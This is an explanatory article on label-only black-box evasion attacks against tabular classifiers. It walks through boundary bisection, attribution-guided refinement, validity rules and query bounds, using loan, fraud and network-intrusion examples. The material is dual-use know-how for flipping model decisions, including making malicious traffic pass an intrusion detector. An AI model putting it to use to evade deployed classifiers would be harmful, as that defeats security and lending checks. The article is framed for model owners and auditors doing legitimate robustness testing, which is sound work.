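# Black-box evasion attacks on tabular classifiers: boundary search followed by attribution-guided feature changes

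## What the attack does and what the tester can see

A tabular classifier is a model that takes one row of a table and returns a class. Lenders use such models to sort loan applications, hospitals to help with diagnoses and network operators to detect hostile traffic. An evasion attack changes a row until the classifier returns a different class, without changing the model. A black-box evasion attack does this without access to the model's internals, using only the answers the model returns for submitted rows. The attack described here needs only the predicted class. It first finds a changed row just across the boundary where the predicted class changes, then undoes as much of the change as it can while keeping the new class. The tester is the person who runs the attack on a model they own or have permission to test.

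### One loan application

Take an invented lender whose classifier returns either "approve" or "refuse". One application looks like this:

| Feature | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,900 | numeric |
| Loan amount | €12,000 | numeric |
| Open credit accounts | 4 | integer |
| Age | 34 | integer |
| Employment | fixed-term | categorical: permanent, fixed-term, self-employed, unemployed |

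When the classifier returns "refuse", a tester can edit the row to see how firm that answer is, but the columns can't all be changed in the same way. Income can change by a euro, the number of accounts only by whole numbers, and employment only from one category to another. Applicants cannot change their age at all. The pixels of an image, by contrast, are all of one kind and share one scale. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 studies and explains that methods built for images often produce unrealistic rows because of this mixture of column types and the rules that link columns.

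Evasion happens in the deployment stage, after training, whereas poisoning happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the data or the parameters (NIST, 2025). Editing the row above and resubmitting it is evasion, while adding false repayment histories to the lender's training data would be poisoning. The method also assumes that the model stays fixed during the test and always returns the same answer for the same row.

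### Three levels of access

With full (white-box) access, the tester has the model's structure and parameters. For a neural network, the tester can then compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small edit changes the output fastest. At the middle level, the tester sees no internals but gets a probability with each label, such as "refuse, 0.74". Attacks that use these probabilities are called score-based. At the lowest level, the tester gets only the label, "refuse", and attacks that use it are called decision-based or label-only. NIST counts both the middle and lowest levels as black-box and calls the label-only setting "more restrictive".

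Suppose a tester who can see probabilities raises income by €100 in the loan row, and the probability of refusal falls from 0.74 to 0.71. Closing one credit account instead lowers it to 0.60. From these two queries, the tester learns that both edits help and that the second helps more. A tester who sees only labels gets "refuse" both times and cannot tell either edit from a useless one. With two classes, a label query (one submission of a record, answered only with the predicted class) yields at most one bit of information. Far from the point where the class changes, it usually yields less, because the tester could have guessed the answer. Small edits are informative only where they can flip the label, so a label-only attack must first find a record close to where the class changes.

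An attack that sees only labels can need a very large number of queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted how often different attacks had to run an image classifier, averaging over 20 images. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Their label-only method, the Boundary Attack, needed 1.2 million predictions and found changes about as small as those of the gradient-based attacks. This count should not be applied to loan models, since an image has many thousands of input values and the row above has five. The count is also for a search run to convergence, and Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer steps already gave changes too small to notice. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

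The best attack available to a tester who sees only labels can never be stronger than the best one available to a tester who also receives probabilities, because the second tester can ignore the probabilities and run a label-only attack. A particular score-based attack can still do worse than a label-only one. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network-intrusion classifier built with CatBoost, a library for ensembles of decision trees. On 1,000 records, the score-based attack ZOO changed no predictions. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, changed 42.9% of them after the researchers had forced its output back into valid categories and whole numbers, and the Boundary Attack changed 9.4%.

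The likely cause is that a tree ensemble's score stays constant between the thresholds at which its trees split. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes ZOO as estimating gradients from finite differences, which means it changes a feature slightly and measures the effect on the score. In a tree ensemble, such a small change often has no effect. This result comes from one model on one dataset, with ZOO at its default settings, but it shows that access to probabilities helps only if the attack can use them.

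In a "labels only" attack, the model returns only the predicted class, but the tester may know a good deal more about the system. They need the list of columns, the values each column allows, and usually at least one row that already gets the other class. NIST's description of black-box attacks is stricter, because its attacker knows little or nothing about the system. An owner or an invited auditor already has the column list. The list may be hard for an outsider to get, and a test that assumes they have it will overstate what they could do.

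### The objective

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, write the goal of the attack as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in V, subject to O(x′) ≠ y

Here x is the original record, whose prediction the tester tries to change, and x′ is a changed version of it. The distance d(x, x′) is a single number that measures how much the tester has changed. The valid set V contains all records that satisfy the table's rules on types, ranges, mutability and relations between columns. The oracle O is the classifier as the tester sees it. The tester submits a record and gets back a class, and each submission uses one label query. The class y is the one the tester wants to get away from, here "refuse".

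Most of the difficulty is in minimising the distance. Without that requirement, any approved application in the lender's files would solve the problem with no queries, because it already satisfies O(x′) ≠ y.

Kazoom and colleagues define y as the true class of the record. If the classifier is already wrong about x, then x itself meets the condition at distance zero, and the attack counts as a success without changing anything. A tester can avoid this by attacking only correctly classified records, or by setting y to the class the model gives the original record. The loan example uses the model's class because nobody knows yet whether this applicant would repay.

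The choice of d decides which change counts as smallest. One simple form, from Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, puts a price on each feature and adds up the bill:

d(x, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ the price of moving it by one unit. Say that €100 of income costs 1 and one credit account also costs 1. Raising income by €150 and closing one account then costs 2.5, and raising income by €400 costs 4. If instead it takes €400 of income to cost 1, the bills become 1.375 and 1, and the order reverses. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also allow an infinite price, which suits a column like age. Kazoom and colleagues square the differences and charge more for features with more influence on the prediction. Two tests that use different distances can both report a "minimal"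 change and still not be comparable.

A solution to this problem is not necessarily a mistake by the model. Brendel and colleagues note in a footnote that "adversarial" means only that the change meets the stated criterion, and that the new decision may make perfect sense. An applicant whose income really rose by €400 may deserve the loan. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example in the other direction, where employment changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This single edit describes a different applicant, and a refusal would be right. The attack finds how little has to change to alter the decision, but someone who knows lending has to judge whether that change should have been enough.

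The problem above is untargeted, since any class other than y will do. The targeted version replaces the condition with

O(x′) = t, where t ≠ y

and t is a class the tester has picked in advance. For a model that only approves or refuses, the two versions are the same problem. They separate once there are three or more classes. Silva and colleagues had four, and their targeted attacks aimed at class 0, harmless traffic, which is the class an intruder would want.

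Every solution to the targeted problem also solves the untargeted one, so a perfect search would do at least as well without a target, but a real search can do worse. In the same experiment, the Boundary Attack changed 10.9% of predictions when aimed at class 0 and 9.4% with no target. Silva and colleagues suggest that class 0 was easier to reach than the others. Whatever the reason, a failed untargeted attack does not prove that no nearby record gets another class.

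### The two stages

The test begins with a reference record, a valid row that already receives the wanted class. For the lender, this can be any approved application. The prediction must change somewhere between the refused original and the approved reference, and the points in feature space where it changes make up the decision boundary. In the first stage, the tester queries a point between the two records, substitutes it for whichever record has the same label, and repeats until the gap is no larger than a tolerance, τ. The record that still gets "approve" is the boundary record. It has the right label but usually differs from the original in more features than it needs to. In the second stage, refinement, the tester therefore moves its features back towards their original values, each time by a fraction α of the remaining gap, and keeps a move only if the label stays "approve". Attribution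 weights determine the order of the moves. An attribution weight, such as a Shapley value, measures how much one feature contributed to a prediction relative to a baseline.

Kazoom and colleagues state that their method needs only label queries, but they rank features with SHAP, a technique that splits a model's output into contributions from each feature, and they do not say how they obtained the SHAP values. If they used probabilities or the model's internals, the attack needed more than labels. A tester who wants to use only labels can compute the feature weights from the labels themselves or from a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the one under test. Both methods usually require extra queries, which should count toward the query budget, the total number of model queries the test may make for a record.

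### Where the method came from

Most of the attack's components are old. Lowd and Meek posed the problem of evasion by queries in 2005, using spam filters as their example. Earlier work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker has only one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, but can submit others to see whether they are blocked. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, their algorithm is an early form of refinement. It starts from the message that got through and undoes its differences from the desired spam one at a time, keeping each reversal that does not get the message blocked. It also tries to replace two changes with one.

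They proved that, for linear classifiers and when every change counts equally, the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. In experiments on filters trained on Hotmail messages, more than half of the runs that got started came within 17% of the optimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list.

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory in 2010 to classifiers in which one of the two classes is a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They also showed that an attacker can find a change close to the smallest that evades the classifier without reconstructing the whole boundary. Tree ensembles, which many lenders would use, do not in general have a convex class, so the guarantees do not apply to them.

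Label-only attacks worked only on simple models or simple data until 2017, when Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack against modern neural networks. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original. HopSkipJump later cut the number of queries by estimating the boundary's direction. In September 2025 Kazoom and colleagues extended this work, mainly by adding a SHAP ranking to boundary search and handling tables that mix numbers and categories. They reported success rates above 95% on five public datasets.

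### Who runs such tests

Model owners run these attacks before deployment, and Silva and colleagues built their open-source tool, AURORA, for that purpose. An owner could look inside the model, but testing with labels alone matches what outsiders will often see. The same test also runs unchanged on a tree ensemble, a neural network or a product bought from a vendor.

Auditors are more likely to have no choice, because they may get only a query interface. In the European Union, they will also have a legal text to check against. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use of AI. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, the law requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and providers must address weaknesses including "adversarial examples or model evasion" where appropriate. The *Article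 15* entry at AI Act Documents gives 2 December 2027 as the date this duty begins for systems under the law's Annex III, which include credit scoring. The passage on evasion doesn't prescribe a particular test.

Researchers also use these attacks to test whether defences work. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Brendel and colleagues showed that label-only attacks can expose such defences. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by making the gradients useless, but the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, still found small changes that flipped the label.

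Lowd and Meek defended studying such attacks by arguing that a classifier's vulnerabilities can't be fixed until they are known. Actual attackers may be less methodical than testers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation.

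## Deciding which changed records count

The valid set V is part of the attack's objective. It determines which records the search may submit, and it has a large effect on the result. When Silva and colleagues let HopSkipJump put any number in any column of their network-traffic table, it changed 81.8% of the classifier's predictions. Their figure of 42.9% is for the same attack after they corrected its output. The tester has to write V down before the first label query, because otherwise they could see both results and then choose the rules that give the one they prefer.

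The tester should also settle in advance how to count an invalid record. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks that classify table rows, use a feasible success rate:

feasible success rate = (records in V with a changed label) / (all attacked records)

Suppose a test attacks 100 records, of which 40 end up valid with a new label, 50 end up invalid and 10 keep their label. The feasible success rate is 40%. If the tester dropped the invalid records from the count, the rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80%.

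### Four kinds of rule

To show all four kinds, the loan table needs three more columns for mortgage debt, card debt and total debt. It also needs employment in numeric form, because many models can't take a word like "permanent" as input. The lender's software therefore uses one-hot encoding, which replaces the employment column with four columns, one per category, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others.

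| Rule | In the loan table | A record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | Open credit accounts is a whole number, 0 or more | 3.4 accounts |
| One-hot category | Exactly one employment column holds 1, the rest 0 | 0.6 permanent, 0.4 fixed-term |
| Mutability | Age stays at 34 | The same applicant, aged 29 |
| Relation | Total debt = mortgage debt + card debt | Card debt falls by €500, total debt stays the same |

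A program can check three of these rules from one row. The mutability rule also needs the original record, so V differs from applicant to applicant. A reference record from an approved applicant aged 51 is a real row, but it lies outside V for an applicant aged 34. The tester has to change the age in the reference record to 34 and query it again before the search starts. If the answer is now "refuse", the tester needs another reference.

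Which columns count as fixed depends on who could edit the record. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) studies fraud detection, where the system fills in some fields. A customer asking for a new loan cannot change how much they previously borrowed, and an online shopper cannot set their own discount rate. The paper's main experiment uses German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, and treats the rejected applications as fraudulent. It marks four features as non-editable: credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age. The paper presents this list as an assumption, and another lender might choose different features.

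Published attacks often leave out at least one kind of rule. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with feasibility in some form. Types, ranges and category encodings were the most common concern, in 38 studies. Mutability appeared in 33 and relations between features in 28. Only 13 studies covered all of them.

### What each way of enforcing the rules can break

**Masking** prevents an attack from changing protected columns. Cartella and colleagues gave their attacks a list that marked each feature as editable (1) or fixed (0), and the attacks kept the original values of the fixed features. They tried three attacks on 82 applications that their model, an ensemble of decision trees, had correctly rejected. Without the list, the attacks changed 37, 63 and 159 protected fields in total. With it, they changed none, and all three still succeeded on every application,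 but two of them changed slightly more of the fields a human reviewer would be likely to check.

Masking causes errors when a masked column depends on an editable one. An applicant can't edit total debt directly, so a tester might mask it. If the search then lowers card debt by €500, total debt stays the same and no longer equals the sum of the applicant's debts.

**Clipping** moves an out-of-range value to the nearest end of its range, and **rounding** moves a value to the nearest whole number. Both take little computation, but either can undo the label change. Suppose the classifier would approve a refused applicant if they had fewer than 3.7 credit accounts. The search returns 3.69, rounding makes it 4, and the classifier refuses the applicant again. Rounding can also cancel a small step by returning the value to where it started.

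Rounding can also break relations between columns. For example, suppose an original record has €80,001 of mortgage debt, €1,001 of card debt and a total of €81,002, and a reference record has no debt. The point halfway between them has €40,000.50, €500.50 and a total of €40,501, which is correct because any point on a straight line between two rows with correct totals also has a correct total. Rounding halves upwards changes the parts to €40,001 and €501, which add up to €40,502, but the total column still holds €40,501. The tester can avoid this by rounding the parts first and then computing the total from them.

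**Snapping** sets the largest of a feature's one-hot columns to 1 and the others to 0. If an attack returns employment columns of 0.41, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06, and the first column is permanent employment, snapping makes the applicant permanently employed. But the classifier labelled the original mixture, which describes no real applicant, and it may label the snapped record differently. Raw values can also be far outside the valid range. In Silva and colleagues' test, unconstrained HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1.

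**Repair** changes some values to make the row consistent again. The simplest kind recomputes any feature that a formula defines. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) does this after every step of a gradient-based attack, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same operator on credit, phishing and hospital data. Recomputing gives the exact value for total debt, but it does not help with a rule like "card debt may not exceed the card limit", which has no single right value. If the classifier also uses total debt, correcting it can change the prediction.

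For rules without a formula, the tester can use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions.

**Rejection** discards invalid candidates, so it never alters a record after the classifier has labelled it. A rejected candidate uses no query if the tester checks the rules first. However, rejection can waste many candidates. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite work in which up to 99% of the rows from generative models broke the table's rules. A random step will almost never satisfy an exact sum, so rejection suits limits such as "at least 0" better than equations.

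### Mined rules and the solver

CaFA finds many of its relation rules automatically. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that must not hold together for a pair of rows. One for the loan table would be:

for all rows x and z: not (x.mortgage = z.mortgage and x.card = z.card and x.total ≠ z.total)

This rule requires two applicants with the same debts to have the same total. It is weaker than the sum rule because it catches a wrong total only if a training row has the same two debts.

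CaFA mines such constraints from the training rows and allows up to 1% of those rows to violate each one, so that a few malformed rows don't exclude a useful constraint. It then ranks the constraints and keeps the best ones. When an attacked record breaks a constraint, the solver frees a few features, holds the rest fixed and looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. It frees the least constrained features first and uses a binary search to keep their number small. CaFA's own attack uses gradients, which a label-only tester doesn't have, but the mining and repair steps don't use the model, so they can be combined with any attack.

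Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of the rules in two ways. Completeness is the share of real test rows that the rules accept. For soundness, they took rows that passed and deliberately broke one of four hand-written rules in each, then counted how many of the broken rows the mined rules caught. On Bank Marketing, a dataset about which clients take up a bank's offer, the results depended heavily on how many constraints they kept:

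| Constraints kept | Real rows accepted | Broken rows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the middle set, which rejects nearly 12% of genuine clients as invalid. On Adult, a dataset about income, their chosen rules rejected about 15% of real rows. Even a hand-written rule can exclude valid records. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, and 99.8% of rows comply, but a 36-year-old student is unusual, not impossible. A tester has to decide whether V should contain every possible record or only typical ones. For a security test, including every possible record seems better, since an attacker can submit unusual ones.

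Rules that reject real rows also make results harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran CaFA and computed accuracy at each stage only on the rows that passed the mined rules. On Bank Marketing, at the smallest attack size, a neural network's accuracy was 87.8% before the attack and 90.3% after it. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so the increase probably comes from computing the two figures on different sets of rows.

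The solver repairs records without using the classifier, so a repair can undo the misclassification that the attack achieved. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a tuned version of PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, on a phishing dataset with a different family of mined rules. Repair raised the share of records that satisfied the rules from 3.3% to 100%, but the model classified about a third of the repaired records correctly. With CaFA's own attack, it classified about an eighth correctly. Some of these records may also have been classified correctly before repair, but only a new query can show which ones the model misclassifies now. The tester therefore has to submit each repaired record to the model, count that query toward the query budget, and record a success only if the model misclassifies it.

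The attack also has to judge each changed record by the model's real decision. Cartella and colleagues' first runs failed on every application because their attack software used a cut-off of 0.5, while the model rejected anyone with a risk score above 0.192. The software therefore stopped at records that it counted as successes but the model still rejected.

A record that obeys the rules may still be impossible to produce. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing sites and tried to rewrite their pages and addresses to match what each attack proposed. The best variants worked for about 55% of the sites. Adding the mined rules gave no improvement over just changing few features, because the mining had missed finer dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link. The sample is small, but the result favors a short list of rules from someone who knows the table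 over thousands of mined ones. Mining also has practical limits. Djilani and colleagues left CaFA out of their comparison because, they say, it cannot handle the number of constraints in their datasets.

### At every step or once at the end

Cartella and colleagues corrected types and categories each time the attack modified a candidate. Without these corrections, 87.0% of the values produced by HopSkipJump and 47.6% of those produced by the Boundary Attack were unrealistic. With them, none were, and both attacks still succeeded on every application. Silva and colleagues used the same two attacks but applied the rules once, after the attack had finished. HopSkipJump then changed about half as many predictions as it had without rules, and the Boundary Attack changed about a seventh as many.

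The two experiments used different data and different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Silva and colleagues' targeted runs show more directly what late correction does. Without rules, the targeted Boundary Attack moved all 737 records it attacked into the harmless class. When the rules were applied at the end, 90 records were classified as harmless, 19 were in some other wrong class, and the remaining 628 kept their original prediction.

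Much of this loss occurs because both attacks return a point just across the decision boundary, in a space where columns can hold any number. The nearest valid record may lie on either side of the boundary. If the tester rounds, snaps and recomputes every candidate before submitting it, the classifier labels only valid records, so whenever the search stops, its best record is valid and has the new label.

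Enforcing every constraint at each step is slow if it means running a solver hundreds of times per record. CaFA enforces types, ranges and categories at every step but runs its solver on the mined relations only once, at the end, and Ben-Tov and colleagues still name the solver as the bottleneck. A search confined to valid records can also get stuck, for example when two columns must change together and either change alone loses the desired label. For a label-only test on a table like the lender's, where every relation is a simple formula, correcting each candidate takes almost no time and is the better default. Silva and colleagues list this correction as future work for their own tool.

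### How AURORA discounts unrealistic records

Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, tries to deal with invalid records in the scoring. The network-traffic records in their test had four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. AURORA measures how far each attack moved the records, adding a scaled distance for the numeric features to a count of changed one-hot columns. It compares this distance with a threshold:

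T = 2C + Σⱼ |median(Xⱼ)|

Here C is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numeric ones. Each categorical feature contributes 2 because changing a category alters two one-hot columns. If the distance exceeds T, AURORA adds a penalty for each invalid value it finds. It then multiplies the attack's success by a weight that depends on the excess e, the amount by which the distance is over the threshold:

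- weight = 1 if e = 0
- weight = 1 − 0.9e/T if 0 < e ≤ T
- weight = T / (20(e − T/2)) if e > T

For unconstrained HopSkipJump, the distance was 147.22 and T was 4.03. Even before any penalty, the weight is about 0.0014, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%.

| Untargeted attack | Predictions changed, no rules | The same, after adjustment | Predictions changed, rules applied at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
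| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 0.12% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 0.1% | 9.4% |

The adjustment left the constrained results as they were. So far this is reasonable, since impossible records should not count against a model. The difficulty comes with the overall score, which runs from 0 to 100:

robustness score = 100 − (targeted success + predictions changed + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

In the worst case, which uses the strongest attack for each aim, the unconstrained tests give the classifier a score of 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07)/3, or 73, which AURORA labels "robust". The first two terms in the sum are adjusted figures, and the third is not. The constrained tests give the same classifier a score of 13, labelled "not robust". Averaged over all attacks, the scores were 83 for the unconstrained tests and 65 for the constrained tests.

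The high score is misleading because the formula counts a useless attack as evidence of a strong model. Discounting the impossible records removed almost all the evidence from the test, and the score went up. Silva and colleagues likewise warn that a user could misjudge a model by testing it with the wrong methods. When few records satisfy the rules, evaluators should report that the test was uninformative.

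The rules account for only part of the fall from 73 to 13. The constrained set included A2PM, an attack designed for tables, which changed 89.2% of predictions and had no counterpart in the other set. If the formula uses only HopSkipJump's constrained results, the worst-case score is about 55.

Even the constrained figures may be too high. HopSkipJump's typical distance was 4.0, about the distance produced by changing both the protocol and the connection state. The threshold allowed both changes, and no rule linked the two columns, so a record could pair a protocol with a state that never occurs with it. Silva and colleagues suggest adding such rules later.

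A test without such rules can still be useful if its results are interpreted more narrowly. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets its attack edit every feature of network-traffic records and presents the results as a measure of the model's sensitivity, without claiming that real traffic could produce the edited records. It also compares the attack with random noise of the same size. On one dataset, at the largest size, the attack changed 64.7% of an XGBoost model's answers, while noise changed 26.1%.

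### When the new prediction is correct

A changed record can satisfy every rule in V even if the model made no mistake. In one of Cartella and colleagues' successful attacks, only the status of the applicant's checking account changes. The risk score drops from 0.275 to 0.127, below the cut-off, and the model accepts the application. Applicants with that account status may repay more often, in which case the model was right to change its answer. This can't be checked against the data, because the altered applicant doesn't exist and has no repayment outcome.

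A dataset with a known labelling rule can. Siegler (1976), in *Balance Scale*, describes a scale with four whole numbers from 1 to 5: the weight and its distance from the centre, on the left and on the right. The dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, confirms the rule. The scale tips to the side where weight × distance is greater, and it balances if the two products are equal. (The page's table of variables swaps the values of the class and the right distance. A valid set copied from it would reject every real row, which is a good reason to run the rules over the training data before a test.)

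A scale with a weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 5 on the right tips left, because the products are 6 and 5. Raising the right weight to 2 makes the right-hand product 10, so the scale tips right. The edit is one unit, stays in range and breaks no relation between features. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will predict "left" and then "right", and the attack will count this as a success even though both predictions are correct.

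All 625 combinations of the four numbers are valid, so an attack with enough queries could do this to any row. A perfect classifier would then have a success rate of 100% against it. To count mistakes, the tester needs the true class of the changed record, g(x′), and a stricter condition:

O(x′) ≠ g(x′)

The two ways of counting can disagree in both directions:

| Edit to the record above | True class now | Classifier answers | Attack counts | In fact |
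|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right weight 1 → 2 | right | right | success | correct |
| Right weight 1 → 2 | right | left | failure | mistake |
| Left weight 2 → 3 | left | right | success | mistake |

The middle row is easy to overlook. A classifier that ignores a change which matters looks robust in an ordinary evasion test.

In tic-tac-toe data, a changed record can also be impossible even if it satisfies the type rule. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991) contains all 958 boards on which a game can end when x moves first. Each of the nine cells is x, o or blank, and the label shows whether x has won. The type rule alone would allow 3⁹, or 19,683, boards.

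On a finished board with the rows x x x, o o x and x o o, the top row wins the game for x. Changing the top middle cell to o breaks that row and gives o the middle column, so the winner appears to change. But the board now has five o's and four x's, which can't happen when x moves first. No single-cell edit turns one board in the dataset into another. Every such edit either makes the count of marks wrong or leaves a game that should already have stopped, so any one-cell "success" on this dataset is an illegal board.

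Swapping two cells can produce a legal board. For example, swapping the top-middle x and the bottom-middle o on the original board gives the rows x o x, o o x and x x o, which is a draw. The true label changes from a win for x to no win, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct.

Most tables have no such rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 6 of the 53 studies tried to preserve a record's true class. Some of those avoided changing features closely tied to a class, and one kept each feature within the range observed for the record's original class. Neither method guarantees that the true class stays the same.

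According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues think the requirement is a mistake for tabular data. They consider an attack a threat if the attacker gets what they want with a feasible record, even if the record's true class has changed. This is persuasive for fraud, where the bank loses the money either way, but much less so when a tester wants to show that a loan model makes bad decisions. In that case, the lender should have an experienced loan officer judge a sample of the changed applications without seeing the model's answers, and the tester should report the confirmed mistakes separately from the changed labels.

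## Finding the decision boundary from labels alone

Once the tester has written down the valid set, the first stage of the attack can begin. It leads from the original record to a boundary record in three steps:

1. Submit the original record and note its class.
2. Find a valid record that gets the wanted class.
3. Bisect between the two, querying the halfway point each time, until the gap is no larger than τ.

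Step 1 takes one query and is easy to skip, because the lender's files already contain a decision for each applicant. But that decision may come from an older version of the model or from a loan officer who overruled the model.

During step 3, one end always has the old label and the other has the new one, so the label must change somewhere between them. Each query halves the interval being searched. The search returns the end with the new label, so a tester who runs out of queries early still has a working record, though it locates the boundary less precisely. With three or more classes, an untargeted search sorts records into "old class" and "any other", and a targeted search sorts them into "target class" and "any other".

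If the classifier's labels are partly random, a single unlucky label can make the binary search discard the half that contains the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes a label-only attack on such classifiers.

### Getting a record on the other side

A model owner usually has many rows that already get the wanted class, and can rank them by distance from the original without querying the model. The tester can then copy the original's fixed columns, such as age, into these rows and use the nearest one that still gets the wanted class as the reference record.

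A tester without such rows has to search outwards from the original. Nelson and colleagues change one feature at a time, both up and down, by 2, 4, 16 and then 256 times an amount they know is too small. In a table with bounded columns, this search soon reaches the ends of each column's range.

Attacks on images start from noise. Brendel and colleagues redraw every pixel at random until the classifier gives a wrong label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) blends the image with random noise and increases the share of noise until the label changes. Random table rows will often break a relation between columns, so a tester who starts this way must correct each row before submitting it.

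Kazoom and colleagues also make larger and larger random changes until the label flips. They keep the last record with the old label, u, and the first with a new label, v, and then bisect between them. Since u and v come from different random draws, the line between them may not pass near the original. Bisecting between the original and v avoids this and takes at most a few extra queries. Their proposal rule changes one feature at a time. If every proposal starts from the original, the expansion can never reach a record that differs from the original in two features, and the paper sets no limit on the number of draws.

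### How many queries bisection takes

Nelson and colleagues give the number of steps needed to reach an absolute gap:

steps = ⌈log₂(G/η)⌉

Here G is the starting gap, η is the tolerance (the gap at which the search stops), and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the refused and approved applications differ by €5,000 of monthly income and each €100 counts as 1, so G is 50. Narrowing the gap to 1 takes 6 queries, since log₂ 50 is about 5.6. The gap shrinks to 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.13, 1.56 and 0.78. Checking the two starting applications takes 2 more queries, for a total of 8.

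No other method has a better worst case than bisection. Doubling G adds only one query, so bisecting from a distant reference record takes few extra queries. However, the line from a distant record may cross the boundary in a poor place.

An absolute tolerance of 1 is precise if the boundary lies at a cost of 40. If it lies at 2, the search may return a record that costs almost 3, nearly half as much again as necessary. A tester who wants the same relative precision everywhere can use the second formula from Nelson and colleagues:

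steps = ⌈log₂(log₂ R / log₂(1 + ε))⌉

R is the cost of the far end divided by the cost of the near end, and ε is the relative error the tester accepts. Each query is made at the point whose cost is the geometric mean of the two ends' costs, √(near × far), rather than their average. With ends at costs of 1 and 50 and an ε of 0.1, the search also takes 6 queries, the first at a cost of about 7. The cost of the record it returns is at most 10% higher than the cost of the crossing it found, whatever units the costs are in.

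The near end must have a nonzero cost, so it cannot be the original record. The tester first needs a slightly changed record that keeps the original label, and finding one takes at least one more query.

### Near-minimal cost

Bisection finds a crossing on one line, but the attack's objective is the cheapest change in any direction. Nelson and colleagues define the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) as the lowest cost at which a record can get the wanted class. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since no record may reach it exactly.) A record achieves near-minimal-cost evasion if it gets the wanted class and

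cost ≤ (1 + ε) × MAC

They then ask how many queries guarantee finding such a record when one of the two classes is convex. Suppose the "refuse" class is convex and the cost is the sum of priced changes from the loan example. The records that cost at most C form a diamond around the original. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, and each corner moves one feature up or down as far as C allows. If every corner gets "refuse", convexity guarantees that everything inside the diamond does too, so C is too low. If any corner gets "approve", C is enough. The tester can therefore bisect on C. With 20 features and 6 steps, this takes at most 40 × 6 = 240 queries. The tester can leave out any feature with an infinite price, such as age.

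The result depends heavily on which class is convex and how the tester measures cost. In the table, L is the number of bisection steps.

| Convex class | Cost | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| The one to escape | Sum of priced changes | On the order of L + √L × D for their best method; no method can guarantee fewer than the larger of D and L |
| The one to escape | Straight-line distance | Exponential in D for any method |
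| The wanted one | Either | On the order of D⁵, leaving out logarithmic factors |

For 20 features, D⁵ is 3.2 million. The exponential bound is higher, at least 7 million queries in the worst case when ε is 0.1. Many attacks minimise straight-line distance, and Kazoom and colleagues use a weighted version of it. With 20 features, no practical number of queries can guarantee that such an attack comes within 10% of the minimum distance, even when the class is convex. A particular model may still need far fewer queries than the worst case.

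The theory doesn't cover most models in use, including neural networks and tree ensembles, and Brendel and colleagues note that methods designed for a convex class don't apply to them. It also assumes the tester can submit any point in feature space. In the lender's table, the corner that changes only total debt is invalid because the total would no longer equal the sum of its parts. Nelson and colleagues list such limits on valid points among the real-world obstacles, along with noisy answers and features the attacker doesn't know about.

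### What changes in a table

Without convexity, bisection still finds a boundary crossing, but it may not be the one nearest the original. Suppose the reference is at distance 50 from the original, and that along the line between them the classifier refuses records up to 10, approves them from 10 to 20, refuses them again from 20 to 45 and approves everything beyond. The first query, at 25, returns "refuse". The search moves its near end to 25 and finishes just above 45, although a change of little more than 10 would have been enough. If either class were convex, the line would cross the boundary only once, and bisection would find that crossing.

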